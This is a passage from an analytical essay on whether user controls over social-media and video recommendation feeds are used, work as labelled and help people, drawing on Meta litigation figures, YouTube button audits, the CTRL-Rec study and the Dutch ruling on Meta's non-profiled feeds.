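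The burden of acting can also fall unevenly. Haupt and colleagues model a majority and a minority who both enjoy mainstream content, while each group has a speciality that the other dislikes. The system bases its recommendations on what new users watch. In the equilibrium of their example, majority users watch what they like. Minority users skip all mainstream content, although they would enjoy most of it, because watching it would make them look like the majority. They also watch everything in their own speciality, including items they don't like. This happens even though the platform's goals in the model match its users' exactly. Haupt and colleagues point out that explicit feedback avoids the problem, since people no longer have to choose between enjoying something now and getting good recommendations later.

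Shirali calculates how much planning a user needs in order to steer a system that only maximizes engagement. In the difficult case, where other users' behaviour pushes the system strongly towards the tempting option, the listener who wants calm music gains from refusing the singer's songs only if they look far enough ahead. If calm music is worth r₁ to them and the singer's songs a smaller amount r₂, the number of recommendations they must take into account is

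H > r₁/(r₁ − r₂)

With values of 10 and 9, the listener has to think more than ten recommendations ahead. The closer the two values are, the longer the horizon, because each refusal gives up something nearly as good. Shirali then adds a button that signals disinterest at a small cost c to the user. Let k be the average time spent on calm music divided by the average time spent on the singer. The condition becomes

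H > (r₁ − k·r₂ + c)/(r₁ − r₂)

If k and c are both 0.5, the required horizon falls from ten recommendations to six. The button helps because the listener can tell the system what they want without giving up every song they would have enjoyed. A saved setting should help more, since one action would cover many later recommendations. Both results assume that the system understands users' strategies perfectly, which real systems don't.

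A platform still has to weigh such a button against ordinary behaviour. Milli and colleagues found in *Choosing the Right Weights* that a signal's best weight is proportional to its informativeness divided by the variance of its prediction. If a "not interested" press is twice as informative as a click but its prediction has eight times the variance, it should get a quarter of the click's weight. A rarely used button can therefore deserve little weight in a general model, even though each press is very informative. In a test on about 70 million links shared on Facebook, weights that accounted for variance delivered more value than weights based on informativeness alone, although the test used the "love" reaction to measure value.

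Milli and colleagues also consider how easily content producers can game each signal, for example with misleading headlines. In their model, this doesn't change which weights are best for users, because competing producers put in equal effort and cancel each other out. The producers' effort is wasted, though. Users can game controls too. Cunningham and colleagues report that people use reporting and blocking strategically to push content down in other users' feeds, and that some platforms limit the influence of those signals in response. People can't do this with a setting that affects only their own feed.

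## How many people use the controls they are given?

The invented example assumed that 5 per cent of users would set the switch, which would be high for many real settings. The estimate of a few per cent at most, from the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, covered a wide range of controls, including muting a word, blocking an account and allowing explicit content. Some platforms had raised uptake by introducing controls when people signed up, prompting people during use, or putting the control on every item. One platform found that such methods could raise uptake as much as tenfold.

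### What the figures count

Much of the data stays inside companies. Some of the most precise figures became public only because American states sued Meta.

In *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) used Twitter's own experiments to study four features that Twitter switched on by default: the algorithmic feed, personalized push notifications, personalized emails and a filter that removed low-quality notifications. For each feature, between 1 and 10 per cent of users opted out. This range covers all four features, though Cunningham and colleagues cite it for the feed alone.

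A later survey found a much higher figure for the feed. By 2023, X offered its chronological feed in a tab called "Following", next to the algorithmic "For you" tab. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues asked nearly 5,000 Americans who used X at least several times a month which feed they were using.

The lawsuits add figures for Instagram. At a trial in Oakland in August 2026, lawyers for the states presented evidence about two tools for teenagers: Take a Break, which reminds them to stop scrolling, and Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* gives uptake figures from internal documents shown to jurors, and Novaknown's *Instagram’s Teen ‘Break’ Was Mostly a Reminder Nobody Turned On* (2026) gives one from testimony by George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist. In an earlier complaint,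 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2023) quoted Meta's figures for an option to hide like counts on posts.

| Control | Who and when | Uptake | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a Break | Teenagers on Instagram, first half of 2022 | 0.18% | Novaknown |
| Hiding like counts | Instagram users, document of August 2021 | 0.72% | Massachusetts Attorney General's Office |
| Take a Break | Teenagers on Instagram, period not given | 1.8% | SBS |
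| Quiet Mode | Teenagers on Instagram, period not given | 8.7% | SBS |
| Opting out of one of four algorithmic features | Twitter users in experiments, 2021 or earlier | 1–10% | Milli and colleagues |
| Chronological feed | Active US users of X, July 2023, by their own account | 24% | Gauthier and colleagues |

The two figures for Take a Break differ by a factor of ten. The lower one counts teenagers who turned it on during a six-month period, while the higher one may cover a longer period or include everyone who had it on.

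The figures for the chronological feed also measure different things. Gauthier and colleagues relied on self-reports from a paid survey panel. Milli, Belli and Hardt used Twitter's records, and their analysis of the feed excluded anyone who had used both versions during the period. The "Following" tab was easy to reach, which may have made the chronological feed more popular. On the film site MovieLens, about a quarter of users tried a control for switching between recommendation algorithms.

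An accurate figure can also mislead. When Instagram launched Take a Break in December 2021, it announced that more than 90 per cent of teenagers who set the reminder kept it on. But if 1.8 per cent set it, only about 1.6 per cent of all teenagers on Instagram kept it on. Mosseri, Instagram's head, admitted in court that Meta had not disclosed the low uptake. Users who kept the reminder on didn't necessarily obey it either. According to the Massachusetts complaint, Meta employees knew that users dismissed it 40 times as often as they took the break.

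Meta has published how fast the use of parental controls is growing, but not the share of teenagers they cover. In May 2026 it announced that the number of American teenagers under parental supervision on Instagram had more than doubled in a year (Mathur, 2026, *Meta gives parents more visibility into teens' Instagram algorithms*). The share could have risen from 1 per cent to over 2, or from 20 per cent to over 40. Mosseri, the head of Instagram, could not recall in court whether Meta had ever disclosed it.

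Meta automatically applies a "13+" content filter to teen accounts on Instagram, and teenagers can't loosen it without a parent's permission. Nearly all of them therefore have the filter, but that doesn't show how many would have chosen it. The share of parents who choose the stricter setting would be more informative.

### The like-count test

Instagram's like counts provide the clearest evidence of how much a default matters. Meta's researchers found that teenagers often compared the counts and felt bad when other people's posts got more likes. Instagram therefore tested hiding the counts in a trial called Project Daisy. One version hid them on every post except the user's own, and a milder version also left them visible on posts from some accounts with many followers. Both versions reduced negative comparisons with other people, and the stricter one reduced them more.

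The researchers recommended adopting the change in October 2020, but Meta left the counts visible and let users hide them. An employee had predicted in an email that "the vast majority" would not change the setting, and an internal document from August 2021 confirmed the prediction. When users had to opt in, 0.72 per cent hid the counts. When Instagram hid them by default, 35 per cent left them hidden, nearly fifty times the share.

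When the counts were hidden by default, 65 per cent of users turned them back on, so most users did change the setting. If the users under the two defaults were otherwise alike, fewer than 1 per cent wanted the counts gone enough to hide them, and about 34 per cent accepted whichever default they got. The figures therefore don't show that the third of users who left the counts hidden had wanted them hidden all along.

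What that 34 per cent would have preferred is unclear. If people who wanted the counts hidden had been just as likely to act as people who wanted them visible, the numbers would imply that only about 1 per cent of all users wanted them hidden:

0.72 / (0.72 + 65) ≈ 0.011

But that assumption is doubtful. A user who misses the counts notices on every post that they are gone, while a user who would be happier without them may never discover the option to hide them. Some people may also come to like a feed without counts only after trying it, in which case the default would have changed their preference.

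The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office quoted these figures to argue that Meta knew an optional control would achieve little. The office alleged that Meta rejected the new default partly because of "non-trivial revenue impacts". Meta said publicly that hiding the counts had worked less well than it hoped, and the office called that statement false. The default clearly had a large effect on what people saw, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an Instagram study in which hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by only 2 per cent and had no effect on general well-being.

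### Topic filters on two forums

People who enjoy adjusting software might use such controls more. LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, redesigned the buttons for its topic filter so that more people would notice them, but the announcement, *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)*, gave no usage figures. The filter is unusually transparent. The front page ranks posts partly by karma, a score that comes from users' votes, and a user can hide a topic, halve the karma of its posts, add 25 points or enter another number. A post with 40 points therefore ranks as if it had 20 on a reduced topic and 65 on a promoted one.

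The Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, has similar filters. Its team promoted them repeatedly, but most people still left them on the default. The team was concerned that posts about the effective altruism community were crowding out other subjects. In June 2022 it lowered the ranking of community posts for new accounts and logged-out visitors, and later thought that leaving existing users' settings unchanged had been a mistake. It then proposed moving these posts to a separate part of the front page for everyone, with a way to opt out.

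Some users supported this plan even though they could already have hidden the posts. One admitted that they hadn't done so out of laziness. Another sometimes wanted to see community posts but found checking a separate page for them too much effort. That user also wanted other people to read and comment on different posts, which a personal filter can't achieve because it changes only what one person sees. Low uptake of the filter therefore didn't mean that users were happy with the front page.

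LessWrong changed its defaults too, adding 10 points to posts about rationality or how the world works. The change applied only to users who had never adjusted their filters, so it didn't undo anyone's choice.

### Why people leave settings alone

Many people don't know what they can change. The Massachusetts complaint quotes Meta research that found many people were unaware of tools such as Take a Break. Few people visited Instagram's dashboard of time spent in the app, and Meta acknowledged that it had not explained the dashboard inside the app. Volichenko testified that Quiet Mode was hard to find. In one study, 44 per cent of participants did not know that YouTube had a "Not interested" button.

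One platform increased the use of its controls tenfold by placing them better, which suggests that people often leave controls unused because they don't know about them or find them inconvenient. If nearly everyone had known about the controls and decided against them, better placement would have made little difference. But a tenfold rise from 0.5 per cent still leaves 95 per cent of people not using a control.

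Even people who know about a setting may not use it if it takes effort. In 1987 John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson of IBM described the "paradox of the active user". People learning office software wanted to get on with their work, so they tended to skip the manual and keep using methods they already knew, even when a little learning would have saved them time later. They also used what they knew to make sense of new software, which sometimes misled them.

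Ignoring settings can be sensible. If a setting takes two minutes to find and understand and saves two seconds a day, the user needs 60 days to recover the time, and can't be sure in advance that the setting will work. A person who uses a dozen apps might reasonably ignore nearly all of their settings. But each app's designer sees only that app and may think two minutes is very little to ask.

Some people doubt that a control will do anything, occasionally with good reason. On LessWrong, new posts could go for hours before anyone labelled them by topic, so a user who had hidden posts about AI would still see the unlabelled ones. The site began using a language model to label posts sooner, but someone who had tried the filter before then might have concluded that it was broken and never used it again.

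Finally, some people like the default. The 65 per cent who restored their like counts had evidently liked the old default. An uptake figure alone can't distinguish people who like the default from those who don't know they have a choice. A platform could learn more by prompting a random group of users to try a control and then checking how many still use it a month later.

### What people say they want

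Polls suggest that many more people want to control their feeds than actually do. YouGov's 2026 poll *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that 46 per cent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent preferred algorithmic ones. Since 24 per cent of X users said they used the chronological feed, about half of the people who want one may never switch.

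The gap between wishes and behaviour is probably smaller than that. YouGov polled Americans in general, including people who rarely use social media, while Gauthier and colleagues surveyed active users of X. Among the heaviest social media users in the YouGov poll, only 38 per cent preferred chronological feeds and 44 per cent preferred algorithmic ones, so some of the gap comes from comparing different people. The questions also differed, since Gauthier and colleagues studied only X and someone may want a chronological feed on another platform.

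Age also makes a large difference. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51 per cent to 30, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57 per cent to 16. Support for algorithmic feeds among the under-30s had risen from 38 per cent in March 2023. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) takes the 2026 results as a sign that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to appreciate it. It is also possible that people who like algorithmic feeds spend more time on social media, and the poll can't show which explanation is right.

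Asking people to pick one feed also hides that many want both. In another YouGov poll, 76 per cent of Americans called chronological display a good idea and 48 per cent said the same of algorithmic display, so at least 24 per cent must have approved of both. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) found that its participants often switched between Twitter's two feeds in everyday use. Their satisfaction fell when they were assigned to just one feed, whichever it was. They apparently valued being able to switch, which a single figure for users of the chronological feed can't show.

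Other surveys report far more activity than the platforms' figures. In a study by the consultancy MTM, 94 per cent of regular social media users said they had done something to manage what algorithms showed them, according to Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat*. That could include many actions a platform would not count as using a control, such as unfollowing an account. People also like, skip and watch posts strategically, as the TikTok users in the previous section did. Many may want control without having to open a settings page. Participants at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop suggested letting people describe what they want to an AI assistant, but doubted that people who ignore a simple button would write full sentences.

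### Does low uptake make a control worthless?

A control can help many people even if only a small percentage of users touch it, though low use is a common argument for removing controls. Meta has more than three billion users, so a control that 1 per cent of them used would serve over 30 million people. How much it helps each of them also matters. A person who has lost a baby may badly need to hide posts about pregnancy, even though most other users have no reason to look for that filter.

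Milli, Belli and Hardt found that Twitter users who opted out of the personalized feed, emails or push notifications spent more time on the platform than those who kept them. Yet in randomized experiments on the same features, personalization increased the time people spent. One possible explanation is that a minority of users prefer an unpersonalized service and use it more when they can have it. Milli, Belli and Hardt remark that in this case user control would be "working".

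The other explanation is that people who change settings are "power users", who were spending a lot of time on Twitter anyway. The researchers tried to account for this by adjusting for twelve characteristics, including account age and the numbers of tweets and followers. The adjusted results were still in the wrong direction, but the available data might not have been good enough at identifying power users to rule this explanation out.

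The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues gives some support to the second explanation. They randomly assigned people who had been using the chronological feed either to keep it or to switch to the algorithmic one. Switching increased engagement with X by 0.14 standard deviations. So, at least in 2023, the chronological feed did not make the people who had chosen it use X more. Some may have chosen it because they wanted a feed that was easier to stop using, so a platform can't use their time on the site to decide whether the control is helping them.

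Uptake can also understate the value of a setting that people need to change only once. A listener who never wants to hear AI-generated music can turn on the filter that the streaming service Deezer added in 2026 and never touch it again. If a platform counts only the people who changed a setting this month, it misses everyone who changed it earlier and still benefits. Suppose 1 per cent of users turn on a filter each year and all of them keep it. After five years, 5 per cent of users have it on, but the monthly figure is still below 0.1 per cent.

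Rarely used controls can benefit people who never touch them, because a platform can learn from those who do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis in which people gave about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. Facebook still trained a model to predict dislikes from light feedback, such as pressing the X in the corner of a post. When it used these predictions in ranking, users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3 per cent, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

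The people who press such buttons aren't typical, so this evidence needs some care. Milli, Belli and Hardt found that users who turned off Twitter's notification filter blocked strangers more often than a random group without the filter. A simple comparison therefore overstated the filter's benefit by a factor of 2.5 to 5. Surveys of randomly chosen users avoid much of this problem. Still, if many people reverse the same default, as they did with hidden like counts, the company has good reason to ask whether it chose the right default.

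Each control a company keeps makes the settings page longer and harder to use, and the company has to check that it works with all the others. Ten independent on/off switches produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions of a product. Milli, Belli and Hardt point out that when something goes wrong, the company has to work out which of these versions the problem affects. A control that few people use and that makes little difference to them may not be worth keeping.

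Low uptake is a much more serious objection when a company offers a control as the solution to a problem that many of its users have. If a third of teenagers sleep badly because of late notifications, a tool that 8.7 per cent of them use can't help most of those affected, even if it works perfectly. Volichenko called the uptake of Instagram's tools "a drop in the ocean". He testified that Meta's leaders had declined to turn on Quiet Mode by default for younger teenagers, and that switching on the safety features would have noticeably reduced engagement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* that a proposal to make the break reminder a default failed for a similar reason. Mosseri said that Instagram later turned the features on by default in its Teen Accounts, launched in 2024, and that usage had improved significantly. NPR's *Instagram head Adam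 Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) also reports that he wished Instagram had fixed Take a Break sooner.

The states' settlement with Meta relies much more on defaults. *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) sets out the terms, which needed court approval. They include a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers across Instagram and Facebook, no access between midnight and six in the morning, and no like counts on teenagers' own posts. But the settlement lets teenagers decide whether to keep the personalized feed, and requires Meta to show them prompts with a clear option to turn it off. If Meta publishes how teenagers respond to these prompts, the data could show how many people use a control when the app puts it in front of them.

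## Do the controls do what their labels say?

Changing a setting helps nobody unless the system then behaves differently. A control's fidelity, or how far it does what its label describes, is easiest to measure by comparing two versions of one feed. Let a₀ be the share of political posts a user would see without a "less politics" setting, and a₁ the share they see with it:

reduction = 1 − a₁/a₀

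If the share of politics in a feed falls from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, that is a reduction of 75 per cent. The two feeds being compared have to come from the same moment, because the amount of politics in a feed also changes for reasons unrelated to the setting, such as an election.

Whether a 75 per cent reduction is good depends on the control's label. It would be a failure for a switch marked "hide", but even a 1 per cent reduction is literally "less". A large reduction isn't enough on its own, because a filter that removed every post would also remove all the political ones. A control may also work on an app's front page but not elsewhere, or work today but not next week.

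### From a press to a ranking

Muting a keyword usually does what its label says more reliably than changing a topic's weight, though someone who mutes "election" may still see a post about "the vote". Both kinds of setting normally last until the user changes them, which isn't true of many buttons and request boxes.

Facebook introduced two such buttons, "Show more" and "Show less", in October 2022. According to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022), "Show more" would "temporarily" raise the ranking score of a post and others like it, and "Show less" would temporarily lower the post's score. Meta has since renamed the buttons "Interested" and "Not interested". Neither pair of labels indicates that the effect is temporary.

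How much it matters that the effect of "Show less" is temporary depends on how fast it wears off, and Meta gave no figure. Suppose a political post scores 0.9 and a gardening post 0.6, and pressing "Show less" once lowers the political post's score by 0.5. The political post falls to 0.4, below the gardening post. If half of the reduction wears off each week, the political post ranks above the gardening post again after about five days. The user might reasonably conclude that the button had never worked.

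The buttons also supply training data, though each press is ambiguous. In an example from Meta (2022), someone who presses "Show less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible may want fewer posts from the cousin or fewer posts about cars. Presses are also rare. A person might press one of the buttons once a month but like or comment on posts every day.

Meta first trained a neural network on related tasks with plentiful data, such as predicting likes and shares. This produced an embedding for each user and each post, a list of numbers that captured the user's tastes or what the post was about. Meta then adjusted the embeddings using the much rarer button presses. The same method gives predictions for people who have never pressed either button, based on their other activity on Facebook.

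The training examples posed a further problem. Models of this kind usually treat an action as a positive example and its absence as a negative one. If people press "Show more" on one post in a thousand, a model trained that way predicts a probability near zero for almost every post, and the prediction barely affects the ranking. X deals with rare actions by giving them very large weights. Meta instead trained its model only on the presses, with "Show more" as positive and "Show less" as negative, so the model predicts which button a user would be more likely to press on a given post.

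This makes the signal usable but probably loses some information about how strongly people feel. A post that hardly anyone bothers to rate can score as low as one that many people detest, if most of the few who rate it press "Show less".

### Interests with an expiry date

Instagram's Your Algorithm looks more like a lasting setting. Instagram began testing it in October 2025 and later opened it to all users in the United States. According to Social Media Today, an icon above the Reels video feed opens a list of topics that users can add to or remove from, and tapping a topic shows examples of the videos it covers. Facebook has a version too, which automatically generates a list of interests from what the user does in the app. In October 2026, Facebook's version gained the chatbot prompt that Hutchinson reported.

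On 10 November 2026, Meta's engineers explained some of how its Your Algorithm controls work. When a user adds an interest, the system gives that topic extra weight for a limited period (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*). On Threads, Meta's text-based network, a feature called Dear Algo acts on each typed request for three days. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta did not disclose how much weight the requests get or what happens when two requests conflict.

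A time limit makes sense because someone who asks for more football during a World Cup may forget to cancel the request afterwards. A temporary boost can also help with a new interest, when the system has no record of how the user responds to posts about it. The boost puts some of those posts in the feed, and the system can learn from the user's reactions.

But a temporary boost works badly for people who want to change their habits. Suppose someone adds philosophy because they want to read more of it, but is tired in the evening and scrolls past most of the long posts. When the boost ends, the model has a record of skipped philosophy posts and may rank the topic low. The behaviour the user wanted to override then determines whether the topic stays. A label such as "try this topic for two weeks" would at least describe the control accurately.

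### How a typed request can reach the feed

A request in ordinary language works only if the system acts on it, even if it seems less coarse than a menu. Carroll and colleagues tested CTRL-Rec, their method of adding a typed request to the recommender's score, on the public MovieLens collection of about 87,000 films and 32 million ratings.

They began with examples of what people might ask for. One language model wrote requests in ten categories, including passing moods, permanent exclusions and hopes for personal growth. Another wrote a summary of each film, and a third scored how well randomly chosen films matched each request. These scores became the training data for two smaller models. One, f, turns a user u and a request r into a list of numbers, and the other, g, does the same for a film x. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results approximates the large model's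 judgement, v:

v(u, x, r) ≈ f(u, r)·g(x)

The system can calculate g(x) for every film in advance, so each request requires only f(u, r) and some simple arithmetic.

That speed matters because large recommenders work in stages. A retrieval stage first picks a small set of candidates from possibly billions of items, and a later stage ranks only those candidates in detail. If retrieval relies on past behaviour and finds two history essays among 500 candidates, a feed of 20 posts can contain at most those two, however much weight the ranking gives to the request. CTRL-Rec is fast enough to use during retrieval, so a request can bring in items that would have been left out based on past behaviour.

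The results also depend on how much weight the system gives the request. Carroll and colleagues ranked all films by predicted engagement and by how well they matched the request, then combined the two ranks. In their user study, the request had a weight of 0.995. If engagement had the remaining 0.005, rising 10,000 places in the engagement ranking helped a film only about as much as rising 50 places in the request ranking. A company that depends on engagement might well choose a lower weight for the request, and users would then get less of what they asked for from the same text box.

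Even at 0.995, the fit wasn't perfect. For "Movies with a green ogre", the top five results were *Shrek 2*, *Shrek*, *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*. The last three have no green ogre, though there are other *Shrek* films. CTRL-Rec also doesn't handle requests about the whole feed, such as making half of it comedies, because it scores films one at a time.

Carroll and colleagues compared typed requests with coarse controls by trying to make one MovieLens user's recommendations resemble another's. Genre and decade filters alone closed most of the gap between users with very different tastes. Adding typed requests, which a language model could revise up to three times, closed about 45 per cent of the remaining gap for those pairs and about 30 per cent for the most similar pairs. The simple filters did surprisingly well, but the procedure used the target recommendations to choose them,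 which real users can't do.

Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, then tried both versions for eight minutes each. On a seven-point scale, they rated controllability 5.4 and satisfaction 5.7 with typed requests, compared with 4.4 and 4.9 with filters alone. They had already seen 5 per cent of the films recommended with requests and 15 per cent of those recommended without. They marked 16 per cent of films as interesting with requests and 14 per cent without. That last difference wasn't statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real change in engagement in either direction. Most participants were film enthusiasts, who may be unusually good at describing what they want to watch.

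### Two audits of the same buttons

Two outside audits in 2022 reached very different conclusions about YouTube's buttons for rejecting recommendations. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, found that "Not interested" prevented only 11 per cent of unwanted recommendations. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that it removed 88 per cent.

Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* drew on data from 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to each suggested video. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension either pressed one of YouTube's own buttons, chosen at random, or sent YouTube nothing. Mozilla then measured how often later recommendations resembled the rejected videos, using a model trained on people's judgements of similarity, and compared the results with those of the group whose button did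 nothing. Mozilla called the effect of YouTube's controls "meager" and found that they did not prevent most unwanted recommendations.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used simulated users. Each was a program with its own Google account and an assigned topic: the alt-right, criticism of religion, the political left or the political right. It watched 40 videos on that topic, for up to 30 minutes each, and then tried 40 times to remove the topic from its recommendations, using a single method. Accounts assigned the "Not interested" button loaded the homepage, pressed the button on the first video that came from a list of channels on the topic, and refreshed the page. If no such video appeared, they only refreshed. The researchers counted how many of the top ten recommendations were about the topic before and after the 40 attempts.

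The table shows the reduction each audit found, along with the ratings that YouTube users gave the buttons in Liu and colleagues' survey.

| Button | Unwanted recommendations prevented, Mozilla | Reduction on the homepage, Liu and colleagues | Users' rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 4.1 |
| Delete from watch history | 29% | 77% | 3.8 |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% on watched videos, 30% on recommended ones | 2.5 |
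| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 3.4 |

Part of the gap probably comes from the number of presses, so both audits could be right about the same button. Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube normally and may have rejected a given kind of video only once or twice, while the simulated users did little except reject videos. Suppose, for illustration, that each press removes 5 per cent of the unwanted videos that remain. Two presses then remove about 10 per cent, and forty remove about 87 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87). The simulated users probably pressed fewer than 40 times, because the topic sometimes disappeared from view.

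The simulated accounts were also easier to change because they had a short history and watched nothing more on the topic after the first phase. A real person may have years of viewing history, and may reject one video and then watch a similar one the next day. Liu and colleagues point out that behaviour like this could have affected Mozilla's results.

The effect also depends on where YouTube shows its recommendations. Liu and colleagues found no significant reduction in unwanted recommendations beside a playing video, where the average change for "Not interested" was −9 per cent. If a person saw equal numbers of unwanted videos in both places, an 88 per cent reduction on the homepage and a 9 per cent reduction beside videos would give an overall reduction of about 49 per cent.

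By contrast, the difference in comparison groups makes the 88 per cent figure slightly too low for comparison with Mozilla's. Mozilla compared volunteers with others whose presses did nothing, while the 88 per cent comes from comparing the same accounts before and after. In accounts that only refreshed the homepage, the unwanted topic grew by 32 per cent on average. Measured against those accounts, "Not interested" reduced the topic by about 91 per cent. The samples are small, though. Each method and topic had five accounts with ten recommendations each, so the fall from 18 per cent to zero for the alt-right means nine videos out of 50.

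The audits also disagree about which button works best, perhaps partly because they measure success differently. "Don't recommend channel" did almost exactly what its label describes. After simulated users pressed it, at most 2 per cent of their recommendations came from channels they had rejected, but another 16 to 24 per cent were on the same topic from other channels. The button looks like a failure if the aim is to remove a topic, but it looks better under Mozilla's measure because the videos most similar to a rejected one often come from the same channel.

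Real users' ratings closely follow the order in Mozilla's audit, except for the bottom two buttons, which were almost tied there. One explanation is that ordinary use is more like Mozilla's experiment than like making 40 attempts in a row. Another is that people can easily check whether a channel has gone, while the effect of "Not interested" is harder to see. The survey of 300 American adults also shows that many people can't benefit from working controls because they don't know about them. Besides the 44 per cent who had not heard of "Not interested", 65 per cent did not know about "Don't recommend channel". Almost everyone knew about the dislike button, which they rated lowest.

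YouTube replied to Mozilla that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. It also said the study didn't reflect how its systems work. The point about topics is reasonable. If "Not interested" refers to one video, recommending a similar video the next day doesn't contradict the label. But users can't tell that from the button, and Liu and colleagues found that pressing it enough times can nearly clear a topic from the homepage. YouTube's explanation therefore fits the recommendations beside videos better than those on the homepage.

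Mozilla's figures are probably the better guide for someone who rejects an occasional video. Someone who spends ten minutes pressing "Not interested" might get much closer to the 88 per cent, at least on the homepage. Both audits describe YouTube in 2022, and the company may have changed what the buttons do since then.

### Controls that only seem to work

Users' answers about whether a control works can mislead, although asking them is much easier than building thousands of browser records or dozens of fake accounts. For *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues gave people an experimental social media feed with settings for what it should prioritise. Some of the settings worked and others had random effects. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the results weren't what they expected, they often blamed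 themselves, even if the setting was random.

Higher satisfaction is weak evidence that a control does what its label says. In Carroll and colleagues' study, some of the rise in satisfaction and perceived control could have come from just having a box to type in. The drop in recommendations of films people had already seen is harder to explain this way, because a box that did nothing wouldn't have changed the list. A third group, given a text box that had no effect on the recommendations, would have shown how much of the rise came from the box alone.

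A control can please people without working, but Mozilla's volunteers felt that YouTube's buttons changed nothing even though the buttons had some effect. The difference is probably how easily users could check the results. Vaccaro and colleagues deliberately studied settings whose effects are hard to verify, and few people can tell whether a feed contains slightly more of what they asked for. But someone who has rejected a video notices when another just like it appears.

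A feeling of control may be pleasant in itself, and if a setting affects the order of holiday photos, it may not matter much whether the setting works. It matters more to someone who has lost a baby and believes they have turned off posts about pregnancy. They may stop looking for a better filter, or open the app on a bad day because they trust the one they have.

A company can measure a control's effect without relying on users' impressions by scoring the same posts with and without a user's setting and counting the difference. It doesn't have to show anyone the second feed. It could measure the reduction this way for every user of every control, and again a week later to see how much of the effect had worn off. Outsiders can't do this because they can't see the feed a user would have had without the setting.

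### A choice that resets

Whether a setting lasts has become a legal question in the European Union. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict someone's interests. Platforms that offer several ways of ordering content must let users easily choose and change their preferred option. The law also prohibits designs that manipulate users or impair their choices, often called dark patterns.

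Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling. But *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that they returned to the profiled feed when users reopened the app or moved between its sections. The setting worked while it was on, but someone who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to choose it at least 3,650 times a year.

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before a national election. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ruled in its favour. The judges found it implausible that someone who moves to another section of an app has deliberately chosen to return to a profiled feed. They held that making people choose "again and again" leads to choice fatigue and undermines their autonomy. *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, summarised the ruling as treating settings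 that don't persist as a dark pattern.

The court ordered Meta to keep a Dutch user's choice when they navigate within the platforms or close and reopen them. It also required Meta to make the option easy to find on the affected home pages and in Reels, and set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, according to CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*. Meta objected that the changes would take six to twelve months. It made them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling and six days after an extended deadline, but about 4 per cent of users still had the old version in mid-March.

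Meta appealed, but withdrew its substantive objections one working day before the hearing (Bits of Freedom, 2026) and contested mainly whether the case was urgent. On 10 March, the appeals court upheld the ruling (Reuters, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*, 2026). It also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million because the original cap had given Meta too little incentive to comply. By late May, Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which can review how the lower courts applied the law but not reassess the facts.

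The order covers only the Netherlands. Fabbri notes that the European Commission, which is mainly responsible for enforcing the law against the largest platforms, had not officially interpreted these requirements by July 2026. Meta argued that the Commission and other regulators should decide the matter, rather than a national court.

The Dutch court rejected a system that treated ordinary navigation as a change of mind. It is unclear whether the same reasoning would apply to a boost that expires after three days, because the ruling concerned a choice between two ways of ordering the whole feed, and a request for more football isn't obviously a choice of that kind. A company could also avoid much of the problem by telling users when the boost ends.

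The feed that Dutch users can now keep shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. This is unusually easy to check because anyone can look at the times on the posts. But a setting can match its label and still take away something the user wanted to keep. Bits of Freedom had also complained that choosing the feed without profiling brought up a different interface that lacked essential functions.

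## Are people better off when they adjust a recommender themselves?

A control that works as labeled can still leave its user no better off. The user may pick the wrong setting or spend more effort on it than the improvement is worth. To find out whether a control helps, researchers compare people's results with and without it. Some of the first comparisons used word processor menus, which are much simpler than a feed.

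### Who should arrange the menu?

Microsoft Word 2000 opened its menus in a short form with only some of the commands, and added a command to the short form after someone used it. Researchers call this design adaptive because the software makes the changes, and call a design adaptable if the user makes them. Shneiderman and Maes had argued about this difference in 1997, but Findlater and McGrenere's *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004) was the first study to measure which kind lets people work faster.

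The 27 students in the study used three menus, each with four items in a section at the top and the rest below. In the static menu, the researchers put the four items the task would need most often at the top, which they could do only because they knew the task in advance. In the adaptive menu, the software kept two frequently used and two recently used items at the top. In the adaptable menu, the top section was empty until the student filled it by clicking arrows.

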